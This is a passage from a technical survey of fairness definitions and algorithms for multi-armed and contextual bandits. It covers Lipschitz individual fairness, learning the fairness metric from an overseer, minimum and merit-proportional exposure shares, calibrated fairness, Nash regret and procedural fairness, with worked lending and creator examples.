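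Nobody can calculate $D$ from data alone, because it expresses which differences between people should matter, and how much. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives the example of a firm with three applicants for two jobs. The first has a bachelor's degree and the second has a master's degree, and both have a year of experience. The firm has to decide whether the first applicant is closer to the second or to the third, and by how much.

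Dwork and colleagues expect a regulator to impose the distance or a civil rights organisation to propose one, and want it to be public and open to revision. This takes the choice of distance away from the firm that profits from it. They acknowledge that justifying the assumption that a distance is available is one of the most challenging parts of their framework, but note that institutions already use distances implicitly, as when a lender compares credit scores. However, a credit score predicts repayment, so a distance based on it treats merit and similarity as the same thing. In *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric*, Gillen, Jung and colleagues (2018) argue that the two can differ. For example, a regulator might want the distance to include only features that people can change, even if other features also predict the reward.

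Ilvento (2019) argues in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* that the rule has not been used in practice because each task needs a suitable distance. She proposes approximating this distance from the answers of a human judge who knows the field and has no explicit biases. *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019) collected people's judgements about predictions of reoffending and used them to test several methods of learning a distance. The learned distance will contain any prejudice the judges share.

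Also, judges can compare only a few of the possible pairs. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) notes that no method based on a sample of pairs can guarantee the rule for every pair. It aims for a weaker guarantee that holds on average for groups specified in advance.

### Excluding a feature by giving it no weight

A simple distance adds up the differences between two people's features, each multiplied by a weight:

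$$D(x, x') = \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j\,|x_j - x'_j|$$

If marital status has a weight of zero, two applicants who differ only in marital status are at distance zero, so the rule requires their chances to be identical. This is the same restriction as withholding marital status from the policy. It applies in every round, even before the algorithm has learned anything. If the lender uses the same random draw for both applicants, the flip probability is zero. The lender may still use marital status to estimate the rewards.

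Unawareness is therefore a special case in which the protected attribute has zero weight and the other features can have any effect. A finite $L$ also limits the effect of proxies, but a proxy with a positive weight can still affect a person's chances.

In the earlier lending example, 80 per cent of married applicants and 20 per cent of unmarried ones have clean records, and approval earns 0.11 on average with a clean record but loses 0.31 without one. If marital status has no weight, the record has a weight of 1 and $L = 0.5$, the chances of approval for applicants with and without a clean record may differ by at most 0.5. The lender's best policy is then to approve a random half of the applicants with clean records and nobody else. Approval rates fall from 80 to 40 per cent for married applicants and from 20 to 10 per cent for unmarried ones, which halves the gap between the groups, but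 the lender's earnings also halve, from 0.055 to 0.0275 per applicant.

Dwork and colleagues prove a general version of this result. When no two people's chances may differ by more than the distance between them, and distances are at most 1, the largest possible gap between two groups' approval rates is the *earthmover distance* between the groups. This is the smallest average distance that members of one group would have to move to give it the same mix of features as the other. In the example, 60 per cent of unmarried applicants would have to move from no clean record to a clean one. Each move is a distance of 0.5 once $L$ is included, so the largest possible gap is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

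A regulator could close the gap completely by also giving the repayment record no weight, but the lender would then refuse everyone, as before. Someone therefore still has to decide which proxies are acceptable, and using a distance also means choosing a weight for each remaining feature.

### The permanent cost of a gradual cut-off

Xue and colleagues apply the rule to a two-armed bandit with linear rewards, in which every feature lies between 0 and 1 and the algorithm considers one person per round. The gap between the two arms' expected rewards is a linear function of the features, so the people for whom the arms are equally good lie on a flat boundary. Without a fairness rule, the best policy chooses one arm for everyone on one side and the other arm for everyone else. Under the rule, the chance of getting each arm has to change gradually, so the best policy uses a lottery for some people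 near the boundary. Anyone further than $1/L$ from the boundary still gets the better arm with certainty.

With one feature, the cost is easy to calculate. Suppose applicants' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and approving someone with score $x$ earns $x - 0.5$ more than refusing them. Let $q$ be the chance of approval at a score of exactly 0.5. An applicant who scores $t$ above the cut-off has a chance of $q + Lt$, until it reaches 1. The lender loses $t$ whenever it refuses that applicant, so its expected loss is $t(1 - q - Lt)$. Adding up these losses above the cut-off, and the corresponding ones below it, gives

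$$\int_0^{(1-q)/L} t(1-q-Lt)\,dt + \int_0^{q/L} t(q-Lt)\,dt = \frac{(1-q)^3 + q^3}{6L^2}$$

When $L$ is at least 1, the loss is smallest at $q = 0.5$, where it equals $1/(24L^2)$. When $L$ is below 1, even the highest and lowest scorers may face a lottery, and the loss is $1/8 - L/12$.

| $L$ | Applicants who face a lottery | Applicants who get the worse decision | Permanent loss per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
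| 0 | Depends on the policy | 50% | 0.1250 |
| 1 | All | 25% | 0.0417 |
| 2 | Scores from 0.25 to 0.75 | 12.5% | 0.0104 |
| 4 | Scores from 0.375 to 0.625 | 6.25% | 0.0026 |
| 10 | Scores from 0.45 to 0.55 | 2.5% | 0.0004 |

At $L = 2$, the lender would lose about 10,400 over a million applicants, out of the 125,000 that an unrestricted policy would gain compared with refusing everyone. Doubling $L$ cuts the loss to a quarter, because half as many people face a lottery and the average mistake loses half as much. Xue and colleagues prove that, for any number of features, the permanent loss shrinks in proportion to $1/L^2$ once $L$ is large enough.

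The best fair policy also depends on who applies. Suppose four times as many applicants score above 0.5 as below it, spread evenly on each side. Mistakes above the cut-off now count four times as much, so the lender minimises $4(1-q)^3 + q^3$, and the best $q$ rises to 2/3. With $L = 2$, someone who scores 0.45 then has a 57 per cent chance of approval, although refusing them would earn more. The lender accepts this loss because it can't otherwise raise the chances of the many people just above the cut-off. An applicant's chance can therefore change when the mix of other applicants changes, even if the applicant and the rewards stay the same.

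### Learning the best gradual policy

The lender has to learn both the rewards and how applicants are distributed near the boundary. Xue and colleagues' first algorithm is for continuous features.

1. **Toss a fair coin for everyone** during an initial period. Its length grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$.
2. **Estimate each arm's coefficients** by ridge regression.
3. **Choose a chance for every past applicant.** The algorithm solves a linear program for the chances that would have earned the most under the estimated rewards, while keeping every pair of applicants within the rule.
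4. **Extend the policy to everyone who could apply.** The solution determines the chances along the estimated boundary. The algorithm then raises the chance as steeply as the rule allows on the side where the first arm looks better, and lowers it as steeply as the rule allows on the other side.
5. **Keep the policy until the number of rounds has doubled,** then return to step 2.

The policy satisfies the fairness rule exactly in every round, no matter how inaccurate the estimates are. After the coin tosses, the algorithm doesn't need to explore deliberately any further, because the lottery near the boundary keeps producing results for both arms.

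That source of data can disappear when features take only a few values. If every applicant in the one-feature example scored either 0.1 or 0.9, the best policy with $L = 2$ would refuse all low scorers and approve all high scorers. A lender that started with a poor estimate might never collect the data to correct it. The second algorithm therefore uses optimism, as UCB does. It builds a region of plausible coefficients for each arm, with $2(d+1)$ corners, solves the linear program for every pair of corners, and adopts the policy from the most favourable pair. With four features, each update requires 100 linear programs.

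For both algorithms, regret against the best fair policy grows no faster than

$$\sqrt{T} + T^{(d-2)/(d-1)}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where the second term applies only with four or more features. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Features | Growth of regret | Regret at a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | $T^{1/2}$ | 1,000 |
| 4 | $T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 |
| 5 | $T^{3/4}$ | 32,000 |
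| 10 | $T^{8/9}$ | 215,000 |

These losses come from learning and add to the permanent loss. They rise with the number of features because the boundary has $d-1$ dimensions and the best chance can vary across it. To prove that no algorithm can avoid this increase, Xue and colleagues keep the rewards fixed and divide the boundary into many small patches. Each patch has slightly more people on one side than on the other, and even a lender that knew all the rewards would have to learn which side separately for each patch.

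The lower bound applies to the unweighted sum of differences between features and to values of $L$ below 1. The regret guarantees also require $L$ to be below some constant, so they don't cover very loose rules.

Excluding features can greatly reduce regret under this rule. Using four features instead of five lowers the growth of regret from $T^{3/4}$ to $T^{2/3}$, provided expected reward is still linear in the remaining features.

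### Tests on simulated and real data

Xue and colleagues tested the first algorithm with one to four features over 1,024 to 32,768 rounds, repeating each simulation 50 times. As $L$ rose from 3 to 10, the permanent loss fell roughly in proportion to $1/L^2$, as predicted. With $L = 0.5$, regret grew roughly as $\sqrt{T}$ in the main simulations, even with four features. These simulations were symmetrical, so the best chance was 0.5 everywhere on the boundary and the algorithm had little to learn there. In a harder four-feature simulation, where the best chance varied along the boundary, regret grew as $T^{0.645}$, close to the predicted $T^{0.667}$.

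The tests on real data turned prediction tasks into bandit problems. The algorithm predicted a yes-or-no label for each person and received a reward of 1 if it was right. One dataset had 43,303 census records, and the label was whether someone earned more than $50,000. The other had 73,462 job applicants, and the label was whether they were employed. The table shows accuracy over 32,768 rounds, including the initial coin tosses.

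| Dataset | Accuracy with $L = 0.25$ | Accuracy with $L = 4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Census income | 74.31% | 76.76% |
| Job applicants | 54.01% | 57.47% |

Loosening the rule increased accuracy by two to three percentage points. But the census task leaves little room for any policy to do well or badly, since always guessing "no" would be right for the roughly three quarters of people in the full dataset who earn $50,000 or less.

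These tests also used protected attributes, including race and sex in the census data and gender in the job data. Xue and colleagues combined all the features into three summary scores and measured the distance between people using those scores, so two people who differed only in sex could be some distance apart and have different chances. They could have prevented this by removing the protected attributes before calculating the scores. The tests measured how the rule affects accuracy, but not whether it protects women or ethnic minorities.

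### Learning the distance from an overseer

A regulator may be unable to write down a distance but still recognise unfair treatment when it occurs. Gillen and colleagues design an algorithm for this situation. In each round, $k$ people compete and the algorithm chooses one. Each person's expected reward is a linear function of their features, with the same unknown coefficients for everyone. The chances of any two rivals, $i$ and $j$, may differ by at most their distance:

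$$|\pi_i - \pi_j| \leq D(x_i, x_j) = \lVert Ax_i - Ax_j \rVert$$

The unknown matrix $A$ can weight features, combine them, or ignore some entirely. After each round, an overseer reports every pair of people whose chances differed too much, but doesn't say by how much.

The algorithm guesses the distance between each pair of rivals, then uses a linear program to find the best chances those guesses allow. The program uses upper confidence bounds for the rewards, as UCB does. If the overseer complains about a pair, the guess was too large. If the overseer doesn't complain and the chances differed by the full amount the guess allowed, the guess was not too large. If they differed by less, the lack of a complaint reveals nothing about that pair.

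Suppose the algorithm estimates a distance of 0.4 between two rivals and gives them chances of 0.7 and 0.3. The overseer complains, so the true distance is below 0.4. If the same two people competed again, the algorithm could try 0.6 and 0.4, and if the overseer didn't complain, the distance would be at least 0.2. In practice the rivals change, so the algorithm uses each response from the overseer to narrow down $A$, which applies to everyone.

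Gillen and colleagues prove two bounds. With high probability, regret against the best fair policy is at most of order

$$k^2d^2\log(kdT) + d\sqrt{T}\log T$$

leaving out the effect of the size of $A$. The number of pairs whose chances differ by more than $\varepsilon$ beyond the permitted amount is at most of order $k^2d^2\log(d/\varepsilon)$, however long the algorithm runs. With five rivals, ten features and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is about 17,000 pairs before constants, so the protection is weak for a firm that makes a few hundred hires. Violations smaller than $\varepsilon$ can continue indefinitely.

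The overseer's task is also demanding. Someone who sees only which candidate won cannot tell whether the chances were 0.6 and 0.4 or 0.9 and 0.1, so the firm has to disclose the probabilities. The overseer must then examine every pair of rivals in every round and give answers consistent with a single distance. Gillen and colleagues leave open what happens when the answers are inconsistent. In *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (2020), an auditor has to identify only one violation, rather than all of them.

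### Comparing rivals or everyone who might apply

Gillen and colleagues compare only people who compete in the same round, whereas Xue and colleagues compare everyone who could arrive. The difference matters when a feature has zero weight. Suppose that feature is sex, and a woman competes with a man whose experience puts him at a distance of 0.2 from her. Gillen and colleagues' rule allows her a chance of 0.4 and him 0.6, or the reverse, and it would allow the same if she were a man with the same experience. An algorithm that predicts reward partly from sex could therefore give her a chance of 0.4 when it would have given her 0.6 as a man, without breaking the rule. Zero weight guarantees her only the same chance as an otherwise identical man in the same round, and there may be no such man.

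The rule for everyone who might apply closes this gap. One policy covers all possible applicants in a round, so her chance must be the same as it would be if she were a man, whoever else applies. The rule also protects people whom a lender considers one at a time, with no rivals to compare.

Neither rule covers people who arrive at different times. Under Xue and colleagues' algorithm, an applicant with an excellent record has a chance of 0.5 during the initial coin tosses, and an identical applicant may have a chance of 1 a month later. Gillen and colleagues defend leaving such comparisons out, arguing that an algorithm should be able to improve without being bound by choices it made before it knew anything about the distance. They also report that if the rule applies across rounds, no algorithm can guarantee both shrinking average regret and a shrinking rate of violations. For example, if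 everyone's chance starts at 0.5 and later applicants must always be treated like earlier ones, the algorithm cannot act on what it learns.

### Whether a lottery near the cut-off is fair

The main objection to a gradual cut-off is that it deliberately gives some people the worse option. In the one-feature example with $L = 2$, this happens to one applicant in eight, at an average loss of 0.083 each. This continues even when the decision-maker knows every expected reward exactly, whereas a meritocratic lottery ends once there is enough evidence to tell the candidates apart.

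Xue and colleagues reply that a sharp cut-off is arbitrary because it can approve one applicant and reject another with an almost identical financial profile. This is persuasive when the options are scarce and the score is imprecise. If a university has places for half of its applicants, a lottery for scores between 0.25 and 0.75 gives people just below the cut-off some of the chances of people just above it. The number of places stays the same, but a single exam mark no longer changes certain admission to certain rejection for anyone near the middle. The lottery also produces evidence about people whom a sharp cut-off would always reject.

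The argument for giving similar people similar chances is much weaker when nothing is scarce. Suppose the two arms are treatments and $x - 0.5$ is the difference in their benefit to the patient. A patient with $x = 0.6$ would have a 30 per cent chance of getting the treatment that is worse for them by 0.1. No other patient gains from this, and the patient can reasonably ask why another patient's different needs should affect their care. The lender's case is intermediate, since a lottery helps some applicants but harms others and the lender.

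A lottery that gives similar applicants similar chances can also still give them different decisions. With $L = 2$, applicants who score 0.49 and 0.48 have chances of 0.48 and 0.46. A sharp cut-off at 0.5 would refuse both, while separate draws would give them different decisions about half the time. The lender could instead draw one random number each day and use it for everybody, which amounts to moving the cut-off at random between 0.25 and 0.75. Each person's chance would stay the same, but the two applicants would get different decisions only 2 per cent of the time if they applied on the same day.

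## Guaranteeing each option a share of the choices

Creators, sellers and job-seekers need to be chosen to earn a living, and an ordinary bandit algorithm gives nearly every choice to one of them. In the three-arm example, UCB gives the first creator at least 99.4 per cent of a million rounds. Over a long enough run, it would still give the first creator nearly every round if the other two succeeded 79 per cent of the time instead of 60. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness of Exposure in Stochastic Bandits*, describe a website that promotes new albums on its front page. A bandit algorithm soon finds the album with the highest click rate and keeps showing it, which may drive artists who are almost as good out of business. In one of their tests, with 14 arms and two million rounds, UCB and Thompson sampling gave nearly every choice to one arm, although another had only slightly lower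 merit.

Joseph and colleagues' rule, never to favour a worse option over a better one, allows this. Other definitions forbid it by guaranteeing every option some share of the choices. The table applies three of these definitions to the running example, where the options have means of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, and adds two extremes for comparison.

| Rule | Shares of the choices | Reward per round | Permanent loss per round |
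|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.800 | 0 |
| At least 20% for every arm | 60%, 20%, 20% | 0.720 | 0.080 |
| Share equal to the chance of giving the highest reward | 43%, 29%, 29% | 0.685 | 0.115 |
| Share proportional to mean reward | 40%, 30%, 30% | 0.680 | 0.120 |
| Equal lottery | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.667 | 0.133 |

### A minimum share

Patil, Ghalme and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Fairness in the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, let the platform set a minimum share $r_i$ of the choices for each arm $i$. Each minimum must be below $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of arms, because they consider it unfair to guarantee any arm more than an equal share. A platform that knows the arms' mean rewards gives each worse arm its minimum and the best arm everything else. It therefore permanently loses an average of $\sum_i r_i\Delta_i$ per round, where $\Delta_i$ is the difference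 between the best arm's mean reward and arm $i$'s. Here the two worse arms each contribute 0.2 × 0.2, for a total loss of 0.08.

Their algorithm, FAIR-LEARN, can be added to any ordinary bandit algorithm. In each round $t$ it takes these steps:

1. Calculate how many choices each arm is owed, $r_i(t-1) - N_i$, where $N_i$ is the number it has had.
2. If any arm is owed more than a tolerance $\alpha$, choose the arm that is owed the most.
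3. Otherwise, let the ordinary algorithm choose.
4. Record the reward, which the ordinary algorithm can use in either case.

Suppose each of three arms has a minimum of 20 per cent, $\alpha$ is zero, and the ordinary algorithm picks the first arm whenever it can. After it picks the first arm in round 1, each of the other two is 0.2 of a choice below its minimum, so they get rounds 2 and 3. The algorithm can pick the first arm again in rounds 4 to 6, then the second and third arms get rounds 7 and 8. This five-round pattern repeats.

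Patil and colleagues prove that no arm ever falls more than $\alpha$ whole choices behind, whichever learning algorithm chooses in the free rounds. An arm's shortfall grows by less than $1/K$ per round, and the arm with the largest shortfall always goes first. Therefore, at most one arm's shortfall can come within $1/K$ of $\alpha + 1$, one full choice over the tolerance, and that arm gets the next round.

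With UCB in the free rounds, learning adds almost no regret. Regret against the best policy that respects the minimum shares is at most $(1+\pi^2/3)\sum_i\Delta_i$, which is about 1.7 in the example, however long the run. This bound applies once the guaranteed choices outnumber the trials that UCB would need, after about 9,100 rounds, because those choices have by then provided the necessary exploration. The platform still loses 80,000 over a million rounds compared with the best unrestricted policy.

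Raising the tolerance avoids that loss only if it also removes the protection. Over a million rounds, $\alpha$ would have to exceed about 197,000 choices to bring ordinary regret back to the order of $\log T$, but each arm is guaranteed only 200,000. Patil and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulation with ten arms and a minimum of 5 per cent each. Regret declined as the tolerance rose, then dropped sharply once the tolerance was high enough that the minimums no longer affected the choices.

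Wang and colleagues list eight papers that impose minimum or maximum shares, including one by Chen and colleagues (2020) on bandits with contexts. The guarantees differ in when they take effect. An algorithm by Li, Liu and Ji (2019) ensures the minimums only as a long-run average. In a simulation by Patil and colleagues, its regret was similar to FAIR-LEARN's, but for a time its arms fell further behind their minimum shares, which is little help to creators who need income every month.

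A drawback of FAIR-LEARN's strict schedule is that whoever arrives in round 7 gets the second creator because of their place in the queue. A platform could instead give every arm at least a 20 per cent *chance* in each round. *Fairness in two-player zero-sum games with bandit feedback* uses this constraint and shows that any policy satisfying it is a mixture of an equal lottery and an unrestricted policy. For three arms with a 20 per cent minimum, the lottery decides 60 per cent of rounds. An arm's total then varies slightly by luck. Over 1,000 rounds, an arm with a 20 per cent chance gets 200 choices on average, with a standard deviation of about 13.

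In a game against an opponent, a minimum share causes no permanent loss if some best unrestricted strategy already gives every action its minimum. In rock-paper-scissors, for instance, the best strategy plays each move a third of the time, which satisfies any minimum of up to a third.

### Shares in proportion to merit

A minimum share treats an arm that nearly matches the best the same as one that almost always fails. Wang and colleagues make each arm's share proportional to its merit instead:

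$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{f(\mu_a)}{\sum_{a'} f(\mu_{a'})}$$

The designer chooses the merit function $f$, which turns a mean reward into a positive number. If merit equals the mean reward, the shares in the example are 0.8/2, 0.6/2 and 0.6/2, or 40, 30 and 30 per cent.

The shares depend heavily on the choice of $f$. Suppose each selection costs the platform 0.5, and the platform measures profit instead of success. The means become 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and the shares become 60, 20 and 20 per cent, although nothing about the creators has changed. Wang and colleagues' experiments use $f(\mu) = e^{c\mu}$, for which subtracting the same amount from every mean leaves the shares unchanged. With $c = 4$, the first creator gets 53 per cent and the permanent loss is 0.095 per round. With $c = 10$, the first creator gets 79 per cent and the loss is 0.043. A platform that is free to choose $c$ can therefore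 bring the best arm's share as close to 100 per cent as it likes.

Proportional shares can also cause a large loss of reward when there are many arms. If one creator has a mean of 0.8 and 99 have a mean of 0.6, the best gets 1.3 per cent of the choices, and the platform loses 0.197 per round, almost as much as under an equal lottery. Creators would also have a reason to open duplicate accounts. If the third creator in the original example opened a second account with the same videos, the two accounts together would get 46 per cent of the choices instead of 30.

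### Two regrets and an algorithm

Wang and colleagues measure fairness and reward separately, both against the best fair policy $\pi^*$:

$$\text{Fairness regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_a |\pi^*(a) - \pi_t(a)|$$

$$\text{Reward regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_a \big(\pi^*(a) - \pi_t(a)\big)\mu_a$$

Fairness regret here is the sum of the distances between each arm's share of the choices and its merit-based share, not the summed flip probability used by Swiers and colleagues. A platform that always chose the first arm would have a reward regret of −0.12 and a fairness regret of 1.2 per round. A platform that gave the three arms 40, 45 and 15 per cent of the choices would have a fairness regret of 0.3 per round but no reward regret, because the second and third arms are equally good.

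The FairX-UCB algorithm keeps both regrets low. Each round has four steps:

1. Put a confidence interval around each arm's average reward, with a radius of $w_0/\sqrt{N_a}$, where $N_a$ is the number of times the algorithm has chosen the arm and $w_0$ is set so that all the intervals very probably hold.
2. Among all the means that fit the intervals, find the set for which a policy with proportional shares would earn the most.
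3. Give each arm the share that it would deserve if those means were correct.
4. Draw an arm according to the shares and record its reward.

Suppose merit equals mean reward, and the confidence intervals for three arms' mean rewards are 0.7–0.9, 0.5–0.7 and 0.4–0.8. The third interval is the widest because the algorithm has chosen that arm least often. The most favourable means are the upper limits, which give the arms shares of 37.5, 29.2 and 33.3 per cent. The midpoints would give shares of 40, 30 and 30 per cent, so using the upper limits raises the third arm's share by only about three percentage points. Ordinary UCB would give the whole round to the first arm.

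The second step is a hard optimisation problem, which Wang and colleagues solve only approximately. Their Thompson sampling version avoids this problem by drawing one possible mean for each arm from its probability distribution and setting the shares in proportion to the resulting merits.

FairX-UCB's reward regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{KT}$, up to logarithmic factors. The bound on its fairness regret is $L/\gamma$ times as large, where $L$ and $\gamma$ come from two conditions on the merit function:

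- Merit must never fall below some positive number $\gamma$. Two arms with merits of 0.001 and 0.002 deserve shares of one third and two thirds, so an error of 0.001 can change the shares completely.
- Merit must not rise by more than $L$ times the rise in mean reward. If merit doubled as soon as a mean passed 0.6, the algorithm would have to know on which side of 0.6 each arm lay, however close it was.

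Wang and colleagues prove that neither condition can be dropped. For any number of rounds $T$, they construct a merit function that almost breaks one condition but satisfies the other, and show that every algorithm has a fairness regret of at least $0.015T$ on some problem. The differences that matter in these problems are about $1/\sqrt{T}$, and detecting them would take all $T$ rounds. The simplest merit function, $f(\mu) = \mu$, fails the first condition if an arm's mean can be zero.

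When arms have features and rewards are linear in those features, the algorithm applies the merit function to each arm's predicted reward. Both regrets then grow roughly as $d\sqrt{T}$, and fairness regret has the same extra factor of $L/\gamma$.

### A test on news clicks

Wang and colleagues tested these algorithms on logs from a news module on Yahoo's home page. Over ten days, Yahoo had recorded 45.8 million events in which it chose an article at random and noted whether the user clicked. Because the choices were random, a new algorithm can be evaluated without bias by running it through the logs and counting only the events where its choice matches Yahoo's. In the main test, they tuned the algorithms on the first day's events, about 4.6 million, and evaluated them on the second day's. Each user and each article had six numeric features. Merit was $e^{10\mu}$, where $\mu$ is the click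 rate.

The fair algorithms' reward regret levelled off quickly, with and without features. Their fairness regret kept growing, which Wang and colleagues attribute to changes in the articles' popularity over time. Results were similar in a second test that used five days of data for tuning and the other five for evaluation.

However, this was a mild test, because the fair policy was fairly close to choosing at random. Users clicked 1.63 million times, or in 3.6 per cent of events. At that rate, an article twice as popular as average has only 1.43 times the average article's merit, and one that nobody clicks has 0.70 times. To make popularity count for more, a platform would need a much steeper merit function, but Wang and colleagues found that steeper functions made results vary more between runs and between algorithms.

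Fairness regret also kept growing when the researchers tested algorithms that assume linear rewards on biological data converted into a bandit problem. It grew only as $\sqrt{T}$ when they replaced the real rewards with a linear model's predictions plus noise. An algorithm that assumes the wrong reward model can therefore give options the wrong shares indefinitely.

### A chance equal to the chance of being best

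In *Calibrated Fairness in Bandits*, Liu, Radanovic and colleagues (2017) derive the shares from the rewards, without a separate merit function. An arm's chance of being chosen should equal the probability that it would give the highest reward in that round. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 1, and another gives 2 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. Their means are 1.0 and 0.8, so an ordinary algorithm would settle on the first. The second gives the higher reward 40 per cent of the time, so calibrated fairness gives it 40 per cent of the choices.

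The motivating example is a firm that hires from several groups, where each arm is a group and each choice is one person. The rule gives each person a chance of being chosen that matches how often someone from their group would be the best candidate, instead of favouring everyone in the group with the higher average.

With yes-or-no rewards there are many ties, which the rule breaks at random. In the running example, the first arm succeeds with probability 0.8. It then wins outright if both others fail (probability 0.16), wins half the time if one of them succeeds (0.48), and wins a third of the time if both do (0.36). It also wins a third of the time when all three fail. Its share is

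$$0.8\left(0.16 + \frac{0.48}{2} + \frac{0.36}{3}\right) + 0.2\left(\frac{0.16}{3}\right) \approx 0.427$$

and the other two get 0.287 each.

The rule depends on how often an arm is best, not on by how much. If the second arm in the two-arm example gave a reward of 1.1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, it would get 60 per cent of the choices even though its mean would be only 0.66. Calibrated fairness can therefore require favouring an arm with a lower mean, which meritocratic fairness forbids. This seems reasonable when each round compares real candidates for a job, but much less so when the arms are treatments and the patient bears the loss.

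Liu and colleagues combine calibration with *smooth fairness*, which requires arms with similar rewards to have similar chances. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every pair of arms must satisfy the following in every round:

$$D\big(\pi_t(i), \pi_t(j)\big) \leq \varepsilon_1 D(r_i, r_j) + \varepsilon_2$$

Here $D(r_i, r_j)$ is a distance between the two arms' reward distributions, and the left-hand side is the same kind of distance between their chances of being chosen. Liu and colleagues mainly use total variation distance, which for yes-or-no rewards makes these distances $|\mu_i - \mu_j|$ and $|\pi_t(i) - \pi_t(j)|$. With $\varepsilon_1 = 2$ and $\varepsilon_2 = 0$, the first arm's chance in the example may exceed the others' by at most 0.4, and the second and third must have equal chances. The most rewarding policy allowed chooses the three arms with probabilities of 60, 20 and 20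 per cent, the same as under the 20 per cent minimum.

Smooth fairness adapts Dwork and colleagues' idea that similar people should have similar chances, but measures similarity by rewards instead of features. This avoids having to specify which features make people alike, but still requires choosing $D$. If $D$ is total variation, an arm that always gives a reward of 1 and an arm that gives 0 or 2 are as different as possible, even if their means are equal. Smooth fairness alone would also let a platform give the worst arm the largest share of the choices, so Liu and colleagues add calibration.

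Their algorithm first chooses among the arms with equal probability, until it has chosen each one a set number of times. From then on it works like Thompson sampling with one extra step. It draws a possible mean for each arm, uses that mean to simulate a reward, either success or failure, and chooses at random among the arms that succeeded, or among all of them if none did. The simulated rewards keep the algorithm from eventually choosing the best arm every time, and make each arm's chance of being chosen approach its calibrated share.

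The initial lotteries can take a long time and still give only a weak guarantee. If the designer knows nothing about the gaps between arms and sets $\delta = 0.05$, each arm needs about 1,660 trials for a guarantee with $\varepsilon_2 = 0.2$, an allowance larger than the 0.14 gap between the calibrated shares in the example. The algorithm's fairness regret is at most of order $(KT)^{2/3}$. This regret counts only the arms that get too little, so it is half of Wang and colleagues' measure. With three arms and a million rounds, $(KT)^{2/3}$ is about 20,800, compared with 1,700 for $\sqrt{KT}$, leaving out constants and logarithms. Liu and colleagues give no bound on the reward lost.

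They also cover the case where the decision-maker learns only which of two arms did better. They assume that arm $i$ beats arm $j$ with probability $v_i/(v_i+v_j)$, where $v_i$ measures the quality of arm $i$. An arm's chance of being the best is then its share of the total quality, so calibrated fairness means choosing each arm in proportion to its quality.

### Fair treatment of early and late arrivals

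All of these rules protect the options. Barman, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits*, instead protect the people who arrive in different rounds, such as successive patients in a drug trial. Their measure, Nash regret, compares the best arm's mean with the geometric mean of the patients' expected rewards:

$$\text{Nash regret} = \mu^* - \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} E[\mu(a_t)]\right)^{1/T}$$

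For the two patients in the earlier example, with expected rewards of 0.8 and 0.1, the geometric mean is 0.28, compared with an ordinary average of 0.45. If any patient has an expected reward of zero, the geometric mean is zero, regardless of the other patients' expected rewards.

Barman and colleagues show that the standard UCB algorithm therefore has no useful guarantee on Nash regret. UCB tries every arm at the start. If it does so in a fixed order and one drug never works, the patient who gets that drug has no chance of benefit. A lottery among $K$ drugs would give each early patient an expected reward of at least $\mu^*/K$.

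Their algorithm starts with such a lottery, for $16\sqrt{KT\log T/\log K}$ rounds. After that, it chooses the arm with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_a + 4\sqrt{\frac{\hat\mu_a\log T}{n_a}}$$

where $\hat\mu_a$ is the arm's average reward so far and $n_a$ the number of times it has been tried. The uncertainty bonus shrinks along with the average, so a drug that keeps failing soon drops out. In an improved version, Nash regret is at most of order $\sqrt{K\log T/T}$. This is an average per round, and apart from the logarithm no algorithm can do better, even on ordinary regret. The lottery is long, though. With three arms it takes about 98,000 of a million rounds, or 8,000 of 10,000.

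Always choosing the best arm gives every patient the highest expected reward, so there is no permanent loss. An algorithm with low Nash regret will therefore stop choosing the second and third arms in the running example, which is appropriate when the arms are drugs but not when they are creators. The measure is also based on each patient's expected reward before the lottery. If two patients each have an equal chance of getting a drug that works 90 per cent of the time or one that works 10 per cent of the time, both count as 0.5, even though one of them will get the worse drug.

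### An equal voice for everyone affected

One choice can affect several people, as when a household shares a screen or a town picks a project to fund. Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, argue that fairness in such cases requires giving everyone an equal say, not only a good result. They cite research in which people were angry that a judge had not heard their side, even though the court had dismissed their traffic cases.

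In their definition, each of $N$ people controls $1/N$ of the probability and can assign it only to the option with the highest expected reward for them. If there are no ties, an option's share is therefore the fraction of people who like it best, and an option that is everyone's second choice gets no share. For example, if 60 per cent of viewers prefer the first creator and 20 per cent prefer each of the other two, the shares are 60, 20 and 20 per cent.

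The algorithm has to learn each person's favourites. For each person, it keeps every option whose confidence interval overlaps that of their apparent favourite. It then chooses the policy that maximises the product of everyone's chances of getting one of the options kept for them. In round $t$ it instead picks an option at random with probability $t^{-(1-\gamma)}$, so that it keeps learning about every option. With $\gamma = 0.7$, about 4,500 of the first 100,000 picks are made this way.

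Caiata and colleagues prove that equal voice can conflict with both equal rewards and the highest total reward. Their proofs use one person who benefits only from the first option and others who benefit only from the second. With three people, for example, the first option might give its one supporter 0.5, while the second gives each of its two supporters 1.

| Aim | Chances of the two options | Expected rewards | Total |
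|---|---|---|---|
| Equal voice | 33%, 67% | 0.17, 0.67, 0.67 | 1.5 |
| Equal rewards | 67%, 33% | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.0 |
| Highest total reward | 0%, 100% | 0, 1, 1 | 2.0 |

Each aim requires a different policy, so the designer has to decide which matters most, and no amount of learning will settle it.

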